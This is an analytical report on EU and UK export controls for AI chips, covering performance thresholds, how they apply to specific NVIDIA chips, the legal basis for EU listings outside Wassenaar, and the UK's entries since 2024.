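The note defines data centres broadly, as facilities that centrally house, connect and run IT and network equipment for storing, processing or transmitting data, along with the power and cooling the equipment needs. This would include a bank's own server hall as well as a cloud company's campus.

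As in 2025, the list covers computers, assemblies and components as well as the chips, and the computer entry now also mentions analogue computers. The update also added masks, reticles and imprint templates designed for the listed chips, which factories use to transfer a circuit pattern onto silicon.

### Six chips against the limits

The next table applies both versions of the EU list to six NVIDIA products. The rates are the company's advertised dense figures, except those for the H20, a chip made for China, which come from press reports. Areas and densities are rounded. As a rough check on the first row, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP per chip.

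| Chip | Peak rate (trillions per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | EU list, 15 Nov 2025 to 19 Nov 2026 | EU list since 20 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Listed | Listed |
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Not listed | Listed |
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Not listed | Not listed |
| L4 | 242.5 at 8 bits | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | Not listed | Probably listed |
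| RTX 4090 | 661 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Not listed | Not listed |
| RTX 5090 | 838 at 8 bits | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | Listed | Listed |

The data-centre note applies only to the band below 6,000, and the 2025 text attaches no such condition to the main limit. The RTX 5090 is therefore listed even though NVIDIA designed it for gaming, while the RTX 4090, also a gaming card, is not listed despite a density well above 5.92. A shop in Lyon that posts a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 to a customer in Morocco is exporting a listed computer.

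The RTX 4090 is also exempt from control, but the L4 probably is not, even though it has little more than a third of the RTX 4090's TPP. The L4 is a small card that data centres use for video and for running trained models. This result is defensible because gaming cards sell in huge numbers to private buyers, and licensing each sale would cost a great deal and add little security. But the note does not stop a buyer from putting gaming cards in a server.

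The L4's status is not certain from its numbers alone. Its die, the AD104, is also used in gaming cards such as the RTX 4070. Entry 4A507 covers a card only if the chip on it is listed, and in the new band that depends on whether the chip was designed for data centres. A seller might argue that NVIDIA designed the AD104 for graphics cards in general, so an L4 contains no listed chip. The more natural reading is that the item is the finished processor as NVIDIA configured it for the L4. If the shared die were decisive, the note would also release the L40S, a powerful data-centre card that uses the same AD102 die as the RTX 4090. The American note leaves less room for the seller's argument because it refers to items "designed or marketed" for data centres.

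The A100 is clearly on the EU list, but its density of 6.04 is only 2% above the limit. A version that ran 2.5% slower, or had another 20 square millimetres of modern logic, would not be on the list.

Like the APP limit, the limit of 6,000 becomes stricter in effect as chips get faster. The RTX 4090 (2022), NVIDIA's fastest gaming card of its generation, is below the limit, but the RTX 5090 (2025) is above it. The next card down in the newer range, the RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600, so for now the limit covers only the top of the gaming market.

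### The American limits compared

Entry 3A090 uses the same two measures with lower limits and more tiers. The following table compares the numerical limits, with the American ones taken from the Bureau of Industry and Security text of February 2025. Holland & Knight's account of the November 2026 rule and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describe new licence requirements for 3A090 chips but no new performance limits.

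| | TPP | Performance density | Only data-centre chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, main limit | 6,000 or more | Any | No |
| EU, band added in 2026 | 1,600 to below 6,000 | 5.92 or more | Yes |
| US, 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | No |
| US, 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Yes, if TPP is below 4,800 |
| US, 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Yes |
| US, 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Yes, if TPP is below 4,800 |

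In effect, the EU band copies 3A090.a.2, and the main EU limit is a looser version of 3A090.a.1. Any chip that meets the EU thresholds also meets those of 3A090.a, but the reverse is not true. Chips on the US list but not the EU one fall into three groups.

The RTX 4090 belongs to the group of chips that have a TPP of at least 4,800 but below 6,000 and are not designed for data centres. The United States lists it, though such cards may qualify for a licence exception. A second group would consist of data-centre chips in the same TPP range with a density below 5.92. None of the six chips is in this group, but an A100 slowed by 2.5% would be.

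The largest group is the data-centre chips of moderate speed and density that 3A090.b covers. The EU has no equivalent of 3A090.b. NVIDIA's L40, for example, has a TPP of about 2,900 on a die of 609 square millimetres, which gives a density of 4.8. The chip therefore falls within 3A090.b.1 but below the EU's density limit.

The difference was much wider before November 2026. The A100, the L4 and the L40S (TPP 5,864) were all above an American limit and below the only European one. NVIDIA released the L40S in 2023, before the EU had any such limit, so a score just under a limit is not necessarily deliberate.

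### Chips designed to fall below a limit

Manufacturers have repeatedly changed their products to fit the American limits. The first American entry, from October 2022, combined arithmetic speed with the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but slower links, at 400 instead of 600 gigabytes per second. The slower links kept the A800 off the list, and it was nearly as useful as the A100 for many tasks.

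A year later American officials closed this route. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the four original paragraphs with two simpler ones, a and b. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that performance density replaced interconnect speed, and that chips just below the new limits could fall into a "gray zone", where exporters had to notify the government before exporting them.

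NVIDIA's next chips for China fell just below the new limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, below the 2,400 in 3A090.b.1 and the 3.2 in 3A090.b.2. Press reports gave the L20, a smaller card, a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of 3.1. The L2, smaller still, had a TPP of about 1,540, just under the floor of 1,600. The lower tiers do not cover gaming cards. For that market, NVIDIA made the RTX 4090 D with a TPP of about 4,700 and later the RTX 5090 D with 4,750, both slightly below the limit of 4,800.

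The limits still forced NVIDIA to give up performance. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak arithmetic performance on a die of the same size, so a customer who wants to train a large model needs several times as many chips and much more electricity. But NVIDIA could choose which kind of performance to give up, and it chose the arithmetic performance that the measure counts.

The EU's limits have had less influence on designs so far. NVIDIA must satisfy the American rules, which set lower limits, before it can sell to China. Every chip on the EU's list also falls under 3A090.a, so a chip outside that paragraph is also outside 3A501. The H20, the L20 and the two gaming cards with a D in their names are all off the EU list without any change made for Europe. A manufacturer not subject to American law would have more design freedom and could, for example, offer a workstation chip with a TPP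 of 5,900.

### What peak figures leave out

TPP measures how fast a chip could calculate if the numbers were always ready. The chip has to fetch them from memory, and for some AI work this takes longer than the arithmetic. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip has to read essentially all the model's weights from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes per second, enough for about 48 tokens per second. The H20's delivers 4,000, enough for about 57. The unlisted H20 is therefore faster on this task than the listed H100, even though the H100 has nearly seven times the TPP.

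The advantage disappears in training. It also shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then use each weight it reads for several calculations. TPP is therefore a fairly good guide to how useful a chip is for training, but a poor one for this kind of text generation.

The different treatment of the H20 and the L4 is harder to justify. The H20 has a higher TPP than the L4, four times the memory and 13 times the memory bandwidth. Yet the L4 is probably on the EU list and the H20 is not, because the H20 spreads its performance over a much larger die. Performance density gives some indication of how advanced and economical a design is, but it is a poor guide to what a buyer can do with the chip.

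American officials now measure memory as well. Entry 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds AI processors, above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package. A January 2026 rule also opened case-by-case review for certain exports to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Independent laboratories must check those figures, along with the chip's memory capacity and link speed. The notice gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. Neither the 2025 change summary nor National Law Review's account of the 2026 list mentions a comparable EU entry for memory.

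TPP also leaves out the speed of links between chips, which matters most when many chips work on one model. Three RTX 4090s have a combined TPP of 15,855, slightly more than one H100, and no EU entry covers them on the basis of TPP. They are not a full substitute for the H100, because each has 24 gigabytes of memory and they exchange data through ordinary expansion slots at a small fraction of NVLink's speed. The slow links hardly matter for a model that fits on one card or a job that splits into independent parts, but they can leave the chips idle for much of the time when training a large model. The H20, by contrast, kept the H100's full link speed.

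A limit on each chip also does not account for how many chips a customer buys. Ten thousand H20s have as much peak arithmetic performance as about 1,500 H100s, but the EU entry covers none of them. The total in the American data-centre rule includes only listed items, as Legal 500 notes, so chips below every limit in 3A090 would not add to it.

One of the EU's 2025 additions, entry 3A502.i, does count across chips, but only those on a single board or piece of equipment. It concerns field-programmable logic devices, better known as FPGAs, whose internal connections the customer sets after buying them. An engineer can configure one as an AI accelerator, a radar processor or a network switch. Since an FPGA's arithmetic speed depends partly on its configuration, a peak rate would be hard to fix in advance, and the entry measures the amount of programmable logic instead.

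The control on FPGA boards counts the inputs to "lookup tables", the small memory blocks from which an FPGA builds its logic, and sets a limit of 1,800,000 inputs across the board. In the official example, a board carries two FPGAs, each with 150,000 six-input tables, which gives 2 × 150,000 × 6 = 1,800,000 inputs. Either FPGA alone would reach only half the limit. If the board instead carried two AI chips of 3,000 TPP each, it would not reach the main limit in 3A501.a.16, because the chips' TPP scores are not added together.

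## How the EU lists items that the Wassenaar Arrangement has not agreed

The 70 WT limit for computers in Annex I came from a Wassenaar list. The Commission added the TPP limits for AI chips in 2025 and 2026 based on separate commitments by EU member states, because Wassenaar members have not agreed on any such limits. Its power to do so is debatable, partly because the public knows little about those commitments beyond the dates on which the Commission learned of them.

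### The ordinary route

Normally a government proposes an item to the other members of a regime, and if nobody objects, the item goes on the regime's list. The Commission then consults experts from the member states and copies the text into Annex I by a delegated act, a type of law that it can adopt alone unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Updating the EU control list takes time even when all members of the export control regimes agree. The update that took effect on 8 November 2024 implemented decisions the regimes had made in 2023, according to the European Commission's annual report on the Regulation, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

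The EU plays little part in the Wassenaar negotiations. It is a member of the Australia Group and an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but in Wassenaar the member states sit individually. They do not settle a common position beforehand, as the European Commission complained in its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024). Cyprus was not a Wassenaar member at that time, though Annex I still bound its exporters.

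### What is known about the Russian veto

In its White Paper of 24 January 2024, the Commission wrote that Russia was reportedly hampering new controls in Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and had reportedly blocked important controls on emerging technologies in Wassenaar. The evidence for the blocking is second-hand testimony, cited in a footnote, that Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, gave to a Senate committee in 2023. Officials from 26 member states took part in the Arrangement and could have known what happened there, but Wassenaar does not publish national positions, which probably explains why the Commission cited an American witness instead.

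The Commission was more direct in September 2025, when it blamed Russia's behaviour since the invasion of Ukraine for the small number of changes that the regimes agreed in 2024. It did so in the explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), the version of that year's list that it sent to Parliament and the Council. The law firm Hogan Lovells goes further in its note *EU updates dual-use control list*, stating that Russia has used its veto since 2022 to block updates to the Wassenaar list.

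These sources show that the Commission blames Russia and that few changes were adopted. They do not show which proposals Russia opposed, or whether those ever included a limit for AI chips. Other members may also have had doubts. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay silent once another government has blocked it.

The regimes still agreed some changes after Russia invaded Ukraine. Wassenaar members raised the APP limit for know-how ten months later, in December 2022. Several of the regime decisions that the EU copied in November 2026 also loosen controls. National Law Review reports that the threshold for one class of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and the one for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. In the same round, the Australia Group, which does not include Russia, tightened a control on machines that build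 DNA. This fits the Commission's account, since Russia would have little reason to oppose looser controls, but a handful of entries cannot prove it.

Meanwhile, other countries had stopped waiting for consensus and imposed their own controls. The United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022, and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment in May 2023. The American chip limits were national rules, so the EU had no Wassenaar text to copy.

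### National lists

Member states could also act alone under Article 9. Spain adopted a list on 31 May 2023 that covered quantum computing, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and other emerging technologies. The Netherlands followed on 23 June with controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, the Dutch government was under US pressure when it restricted exports by ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

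Lithuania's list of 28 June 2023, an outlier, prohibited exports of goods under a range of customs codes, from aircraft engines to measuring devices, to keep them out of the war against Ukraine. Hogan Lovells also names France, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the states with national controls on emerging technologies.

There is no good evidence that any of these lists covered AI chips. According to VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023), the first official compilation, which contained the Dutch and Spanish lists, covered devices for producing semiconductors or quantum computers and related electronic assemblies. The later compilation covered quantum technology, additive manufacturing and chipmaking equipment, according to *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a 2025 EU slide deck.

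Most likely, no member state had an entry for AI chips before November 2025, whereas Great Britain had listed them in April 2024. The closest to an exception is Finland, whose draft list of November 2023 included "integrated circuits". That could mean accelerators, but it could equally mean chips that work at the extremely low temperatures many quantum computers need, which the EU added to Annex I in 2025. Hogan Lovells warns that the national lists differ in coverage, so a dispute over, say, a shipment of H100s from Italy in early 2025 would require checking the Italian list as it stood then.

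National lists have weaknesses that would have mattered for chips too. Under Article 10, a member state can apply another state's published list only to exporters it has warned. Most states were giving these warnings, or planned to, in individual notices that only the recipient sees. A company that receives no notice can go on exporting. Some states also lacked the legal basis to adopt their own list.

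The Commission's main worry was "forum shopping". A Spanish manufacturer that cannot export a quantum device directly might sell it to a customer in a member state with no such control, and the customer could then lawfully send it abroad. Article 11 of the Regulation partly addresses this. Member states may choose to require a licence for the sale within the EU, but only if the seller or the authority knows at the time of the sale that the item will leave the EU and the item will not be processed before then.

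More than half of the member states have controls beyond Annex I, according to a European Parliament research briefing summarised in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). In April 2025 the Commission issued a recommendation on coordinating national lists. In its White Paper, it had planned for governments to share their drafts with each other and invite comments, but a recommendation does not bind them. National lists have remained in use since the EU made its own additions. Global Sanctions reports that the July 2026 compilation includes material from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland.

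### From commitments to the 500 series

The White Paper offered two ways to put the blocked items into Annex I itself. The Commission could propose an ordinary law for Parliament and the Council to adopt jointly, or it could use a delegated act if the member states first confirmed that they had made international commitments to control the items. The Commission chose the delegated act and has now used that route twice.

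| Step | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Member states tell the Commission of their commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Commission adopts the delegated act | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Official Journal publishes it | 14 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| List takes effect | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |
| Days from first step to last | 176 | 219 |
| AI chips added | TPP of 6,000 or more | Data-centre chips from 1,600 up to 6,000, if dense enough |

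The Commission sent the documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June 2025, less than two weeks after hearing from the member states. On 12 June it consulted the Dual-Use Coordination Group, a group of national experts chaired by the Commission. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected after the adoption in September.

Much of the new series covers subjects that were already on national lists. The EU slides illustrate it with a quantum computer and an ASML lithography machine, both from fields that Spain or the Netherlands had already controlled. The AI chip entry probably had no national precedent within the EU. Its text resembles the American entry 3A090 and may have come from the US, but the Commission has not explained how the member states arrived at it.

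Besides chips, the commitments of April 2026 covered equipment for making silicon carbide fibres, know-how for gas turbine compressors and databases for equipment that jams or sets off roadside bombs. The same update removed one EU-only control, on certain technology for quantum computers, from the 500 series.

### Whether Article 17 allows it

The Commission's legal case has three steps:

1. Article 17 lets it amend Annex I in conformity with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes.
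2. The member states have accepted commitments, as members of Wassenaar, to control items that Wassenaar as a whole has not agreed.
3. The Commission may therefore add those items to Annex I.

The conclusion follows if the Commission is right about both what Article 17 means and the nature of the commitments, but critics could dispute either point.

The dispute over Article 17 is about the phrase "as members of". The Commission reads it as describing the capacity in which a state makes a promise, so France and Germany can promise, as Wassenaar members, to control a chip even if Russia refuses to. On a stricter reading, a state accepts a commitment as a member only when the regime adopts it, and Wassenaar adopts nothing without consensus.

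Parts of the Regulation support the strict reading. Recital 10 of the preamble, on new risks from emerging technologies, envisages that member states will coordinate their national responses and then seek equivalent controls "at the multilateral level". It does not mention adding items to Annex I on the basis of national agreement alone. Annex I itself begins by describing its contents as internationally agreed controls. In January 2024 the Commission wrote that the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except in very limited areas such as cyber-surveillance, and Article 17 has not been amended since.

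The Commission can fairly reply that Article 17 refers to the commitments that states have accepted, and that its drafters could have written "decisions of the regimes" if they had meant that. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it. The Commission also raised the possibility of a delegated act in the same White Paper, so it did not simply change its mind. On the wording alone, the Commission's argument is stronger, but the preamble suggests that the legislators did not have this use of the power in mind.

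According to the recital in the European Commission's 2025 act, the member states "have all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments". If Cyprus was still outside Wassenaar, it cannot have accepted anything as a member. The word "also" may be there to cover this gap. But if the gap invalidated the act, it would also invalidate every ordinary Wassenaar update, and the EU has applied those in Cyprus for years.

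It is less clear to whom the states made their commitments. The 2025 act and its memorandum don't specify whether they made them to one another, to friendly Wassenaar members such as Japan and the United States, or only to the Commission. If the Commission was the only recipient, the argument is circular, because the member states' request to list an item would count as the commitment that justifies listing it, and the requirement of an international commitment would no longer restrain anyone. In the White Paper, the Commission required that states take on the commitments "internationally". The Brussels Times reports that states accepted the new commitments in the 2026 update within Wassenaar, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that they accepted them as participants in it. Both descriptions fit an agreement among like-minded members, but neither identifies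 the other parties.

The memorandum describes the items as "not yet" on the Wassenaar list, which implies that the EU has only listed them earlier. If the deadlock lasts, some of them may never be added to the Wassenaar list.

The 2025 act is also hard to check because the commitments behind it are secret. When Wassenaar changes a limit, it publishes the new list, and anyone can compare it with Annex I. The 2025 act gives the date of the member states' notification but does not reproduce their commitments, so an outsider cannot confirm that the states promised to control chips from a TPP of 6,000 and not some other figure. An exporter also cannot tell whether the Commission's drafters introduced the error in the 16-bit example in the EU's technical notes or copied it from the original text.

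In the Commission's defence, the governments know what they promised, and their experts could have protested in June 2025 if the draft had gone beyond that. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* likewise describes the additions as controls that member states endorsed after the regimes failed to agree unanimously. This is good evidence that the commitments exist, but weaker evidence that they are of the kind Article 17 requires. The fact that Parliament and the Council did not object doesn't settle that either, because the EU's courts can still annul a delegated act that exceeds the Commission's powers.

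In *Leifer* and *Werner*, both decided on 17 October 1995, the Court of Justice held that restrictions on exports of dual-use goods belong to the EU's common commercial policy, even when their purpose is foreign policy or security. It rejected an argument similar to another objection a government might raise, that military risk is its own responsibility and not the Commission's. The rulings show that the EU may control AI chips, but not that the Commission may do so by delegated act, since the EU could also have used an ordinary law.

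In practice, national governments have kept a good deal of control. They still decide on licences and can adopt national lists, and both times the Commission waited for member states to notify their commitments before it acted. Many experts see a consolidation of EU power, according to the parliamentary briefing, but Holland High Tech's headline that the EU "takes over" export control is too strong. For items outside the regimes' lists, the Commission has in effect replaced the consent of every Wassenaar member with the consent of every EU member. Russia can no longer block an entry, but Hungary or Malta might now be able to. Article 17 does not specify whether all 27 member states must agree, and the Commission has not had to settle the question because in 2025 it could write that "all" of them had.

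An ordinary law would have removed most of these doubts but would have taken longer to negotiate. The Commission's case is reasonable but not secure, and publishing the commitments would be the simplest way to strengthen it.

### The renewal of the power and the evaluation of the Regulation

The Commission's power to adopt these acts originally ran for five years from 9 September 2021. Under Article 18, it renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends, so the deadline was early June 2026. The Commission also had to report on its use of the power by December 2025.

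The European Commission delivered its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on 24 July 2026, more than seven months late and after the deadline for opposing renewal had passed. The report counts seven delegated acts up to December 2025, of which six updated the dual-use list and one removed Russia from the EU's general licences. It mentions the additional Wassenaar commitments in a single sentence, without defending the legal basis, and concludes that there is a "clear need" for renewal.

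The timing matters for AI chips because the Commission adopted the 2026 list on 14 September, a few days after the first five years ended, so that list depends on the renewal. The late report probably does not prevent renewal, since Article 18 makes renewal depend on the absence of opposition, not on the report. Parliament and the Council can also revoke the power at any time, but existing lists would remain in force.

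A broader review has begun. The Regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it and report the main findings between September 2026 and September 2028. In the White Paper, the Commission had wanted to start in the first quarter of 2025. It had launched the evaluation by 25 June 2026, when it published *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The work includes targeted surveys, a public consultation and later interviews with companies, according to PwC's *EU Commission*. The evaluation is meant to find out whether the Regulation has achieved its objectives, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* by the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland.

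The evaluation does not change Article 17. The Commission would have to propose an amendment, and Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it. In 2024, the Commission had already raised the possibility of a new provision for introducing common EU controls quickly, without a full legislative procedure each time. Such a provision could give future chip entries a firmer legal basis. It could also let the EU list a chip over a member state's objection, which gives some governments a reason to prefer the present arrangement.

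## How the UK has controlled AI chips since 2024

British ministers used their own powers to list AI chips on 1 April 2024, while EU governments were still looking for a legal route around the Wassenaar deadlock. The EU listed them more than nineteen months later. The first UK entry left out a chip that NVIDIA had designed a year earlier to avoid the same test in American law.

Until then, British exporters of AI hardware had to check only the general entries. Entry 4A003.b covered a server with eight H100s but not a workstation with one.

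### The entries of April 2024

The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024 are numbered SI 2024/346. (SI stands for statutory instrument, a law that ministers make under powers from an Act.) In them the UK government added an entry for chips, PL9013.a.4, to Schedule 3 of the Export Control Order. A chip had to meet two conditions:

- a TPP of 6,000 or more;
- a total data rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, over its connections to other chips except volatile memory.

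A companion entry, PL9014.a.2, covered computers, electronic assemblies and components containing at least one such chip. Both entries applied to every destination. They also applied throughout the UK, because that part of the instrument extended to Northern Ireland, whereas its changes to the assimilated Regulation extended only to Great Britain.

The drafters listed technology for developing or producing the chips but exempted "process design kits", the software tools that help a factory's customers fit their designs to its production line. They also listed software specially designed for developing computers that contain the chips, but not software for developing the chips themselves.

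The 2024 formula for TPP also differed from the one the EU later adopted. It multiplied the rate of all operations, not just multiply-accumulate operations, by their bit length. The official example is a chip with two processors, each performing 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. The two formulas usually give the same result for a rate taken from a data sheet.

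The EU and British formulas can give different results when a chip's outputs are longer than its inputs. When a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps the total in 32 bits, the EU formula counts 8 bits. The British note used the highest bit length of "any input or output", which, read literally, makes this a 32-bit operation and quadruples the TPP. On that reading, the A100's TPP would be 19,968 instead of 4,992, and since its links are fast enough, it would have been on the British list two and a half years before it was on the EU's.

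Ministers probably did not intend this reading. Manufacturers label their rates by the length of the inputs, and the official example gives only one length. The literal reading would also have reduced the effective limit from 6,000 to 1,500 for many 8-bit chips. Still, it is the plain meaning of the text, so a cautious exporter of A100s in 2024 would have asked the Export Control Joint Unit before shipping.

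The drafters used another rule for hardware that does not run ordinary instructions, such as circuits that hold a network's weights in place. A unit that updates its output from N inputs counts as performing 2N − 1 operations, and each adjustable weight is an input. A unit combining 100 signals with 100 stored weights has 200 inputs, so it performs 399 operations. The EU counts multiply-accumulates instead, which gives 200. For analogue units, which have no bit length of their own, the note multiplied the rate by 8.

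### Testing the entry on the H800

The data-rate condition made a bigger practical difference than the arithmetic. NVIDIA built the H800 for Chinese customers after the United States restricted the H100 in October 2022. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 at the precisions used for AI, and so the same TPP of 15,832, but NVIDIA cut the speed of its NVLink connections from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The expansion-slot connection adds 128, for a total of 528. The H800's performance was more than two and a half times the British limit, but the chip was not on the list because its data rate was too low.

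The next table applies the 2024 entry to five NVIDIA chips. The data rates combine NVLink, where the chip has it, with the expansion-slot connection. The last column shows the result if the 6,000 limit applied alone, as it does in the EU's main entry.

| Chip | TPP, using input length | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | PL9013.a.4 as first made | Limit of 6,000 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Listed | Listed |
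| H800 | 15,832 | 528 | Not listed | Listed |
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Listed only if output length counts | Not listed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 | Listed only if output length counts | Not listed |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 128 | Not listed | Listed |

The H800 was still suitable for training despite its slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

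In substance, the UK copied the first American test but raised the performance limit. The US entry of October 2022 used the same figure of 600 gigabytes per second and the same 2N − 1 rule, with a performance limit of 4,800. The US dropped the data-rate condition from November 2023, and it is absent from the later limits set out in Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). British ministers made their regulations on 7 March 2024, nearly four months after American exporters had stopped using the old test.

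The reason for the data-rate condition is less clear. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2024/04* (2024), the UK had committed to the new controls along with other like-minded countries, which Mondaq calls the "Wassenaar Minus One" group. Officials cannot easily redraft a text agreed with several other governments when one of them changes its mind. If the group had settled the wording before October 2023, that would explain the condition, but neither the notice nor the explanatory note to the regulations gives a reason for it.

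The data-rate condition had some merit. Training a large model on many chips requires fast links, which gaming cards lack, so the British entry spared gaming PCs that the EU's main limit now catches. But by March 2024 the H800, which was designed to stay under a data-rate limit, had been on the market for about a year and had shown how easily a manufacturer could do this. The British drafters could instead have exempted gaming cards with a condition about data centres, as the Americans had done for chips below 4,800.

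The gap probably let few chips through. NVIDIA's chips are made in Taiwan, and American re-export rules apply to them wherever they go next. The UK government published no impact assessment for the 2024 regulations because it expected no significant effect on business, which suggests it knew of few British exports of this kind.

### What the entry was for

In April 2024, the Export Control Joint Unit announced new control entries, including PL9013.a.4, for quantum, cryogenic and semiconductor technologies, additive manufacturing equipment and advanced materials. The announcement did not present PL9013.a.4 as an AI measure, but the regulations show its connection to AI. A note to the entry lists GPUs, TPUs and neural processors, and the examples of a "primitive computational unit" begin with artificial neurons.

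Eleven months later, the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) described the entry more plainly, as aimed at high-end chips "most suitable for AI training". This is weaker evidence of what ministers had in mind in 2024 than a statement made at the time would be. But the unit runs the control, and its description fits the original wording, since a buyer who wants both fast arithmetic and fast links usually wants to train models.

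### Two changes in 2025

The same notice announced that the government would amend the entry's "technical parameters". Ministers did this on 28 April through *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (UK Government, 2025; SI 2025/532), which took effect on 20 May. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/13* (2025) calls the changes to PL9013.a.4 "administrative amendments" and does not give the new parameters.

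That label is weak evidence that the change was minor. Deleting the data-rate condition would also be an amendment to the technical parameters, and it would have put the H800 on the list. The 2024 text and the notices are therefore not enough to establish whether an H800 or an RTX 5090 that left the UK between 20 May and 15 December 2025 was controlled. That requires checking Schedule 3 as amended by SI 2025/532.

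The second change moved these controls to Great Britain's own Annex I on 16 December 2025, through SI 2025/1197. The computer entry, PL9014.a.2, became 4A507, and 3A501.a.16 covers chips. The Export Control Joint Unit lists 17 entries that moved and six that were new to the British list, including the FPGA boards in 3A502.i. So the UK had controlled most of the shared items, including AI chips, before the EU did, and a few only afterwards.

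Northern Ireland was the main reason for the move. When the EU's 2025 list took effect there on 15 November, an exporter in Belfast had to check the same H100 against two entries, the EU's 3A501.a.16 and the UK's PL9013.a.4. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/29* (2025) lists aligning with the EU and avoiding such duplication as aims. The explanatory memorandum to the regulations, which Baker McKenzie quotes, adds the aim to "avoid regulatory divergence" between Great Britain and Northern Ireland.

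To align the two lists, ministers had to adopt the EU's limit, which has no data-rate condition and counts only the length of the inputs. As a result, the H800 and the RTX 5090 were on the British list from 16 December 2025 at the latest, and the A100 could no longer qualify because of its 32-bit results. British ministers' own chip entry also moved from Schedule 3, which covers the whole UK, to Great Britain's Annex I, which does not cover Northern Ireland.

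### Does the UK have a control of its own on compute?

The UK's control lists have contained an entry written for AI chips since 1 April 2024. The claim that the UK has no bespoke compute control is therefore false if it means that the lists have no such entry. The first version covered the H100 but not the H800, so it was poorly aimed, though it was still a control on AI chips.

Lawyers who follow the control lists do not make this mistake. Mondaq's article repeats the official description of PL9013.a.4 as a control on chips for AI training, and treats the planned amendment as a sign that such chips remain a British priority. The mistake is easier to make for someone who reads only the government's announcements, because ministers introduced the entry under the heading of emerging technologies, its original number no longer exists, and the Export Control Joint Unit's table describes its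 replacement only as "Advanced ICs".

The evidence much better supports the other version of the claim, that the UK has no compute regime like the American one. The American rules that Holland & Knight describe cover data centres that sell computing power to certain foreign companies, and firms that design, make and package advanced chips. SI 2024/346, SI 2025/532 and SI 2025/1197 add items to the control lists, move items or adjust their limits, but impose no comparable rules on AI hardware. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists only five changes to export control legislation that year: the two British instruments and three EU measures concerning Northern Ireland, which deal with the dual-use list, firearms and goods that could be used for torture.

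Officials also examined in 2023 and 2024 whether export controls were keeping pace with emerging technologies, finishing in summer 2025. The National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that oversees security policy, agreed that the system was "agile and effective" at managing the risks. Its published recommendations are for closer work across government, more coordination with other countries and better guidance for exporters. The annual report gives only some of the conclusions, so ministers may have discussed a compute regime in private, but nothing in the published part points towards one.

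The British rule that comes closest to controlling the use of AI computers covers know-how. The 2024 regulations listed technology for the "use" of a computer containing listed chips, which could include unpublished instructions for installing or repairing it. A British engineer who emails such instructions to a data centre abroad may need a licence even though no hardware moves. The entry doesn't restrict renting time on a server in London, however many chips the customer uses, because the customer receives the results of calculations rather than the know-how for running the machine.

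### An A100 server in Belfast and in Birmingham

The alignment reached in December 2025 lasted less than a year. The National Law Review reports that the EU's new band for data-centre chips took effect on 20 November 2026, and it applied in Northern Ireland from the same day. Great Britain does not appear to have followed yet. The latest entry in the Export Control Joint Unit's *Notices to exporters*, NTE 2026/24, covers "proposed amendments to UK strategic export controls" rather than regulations already made.

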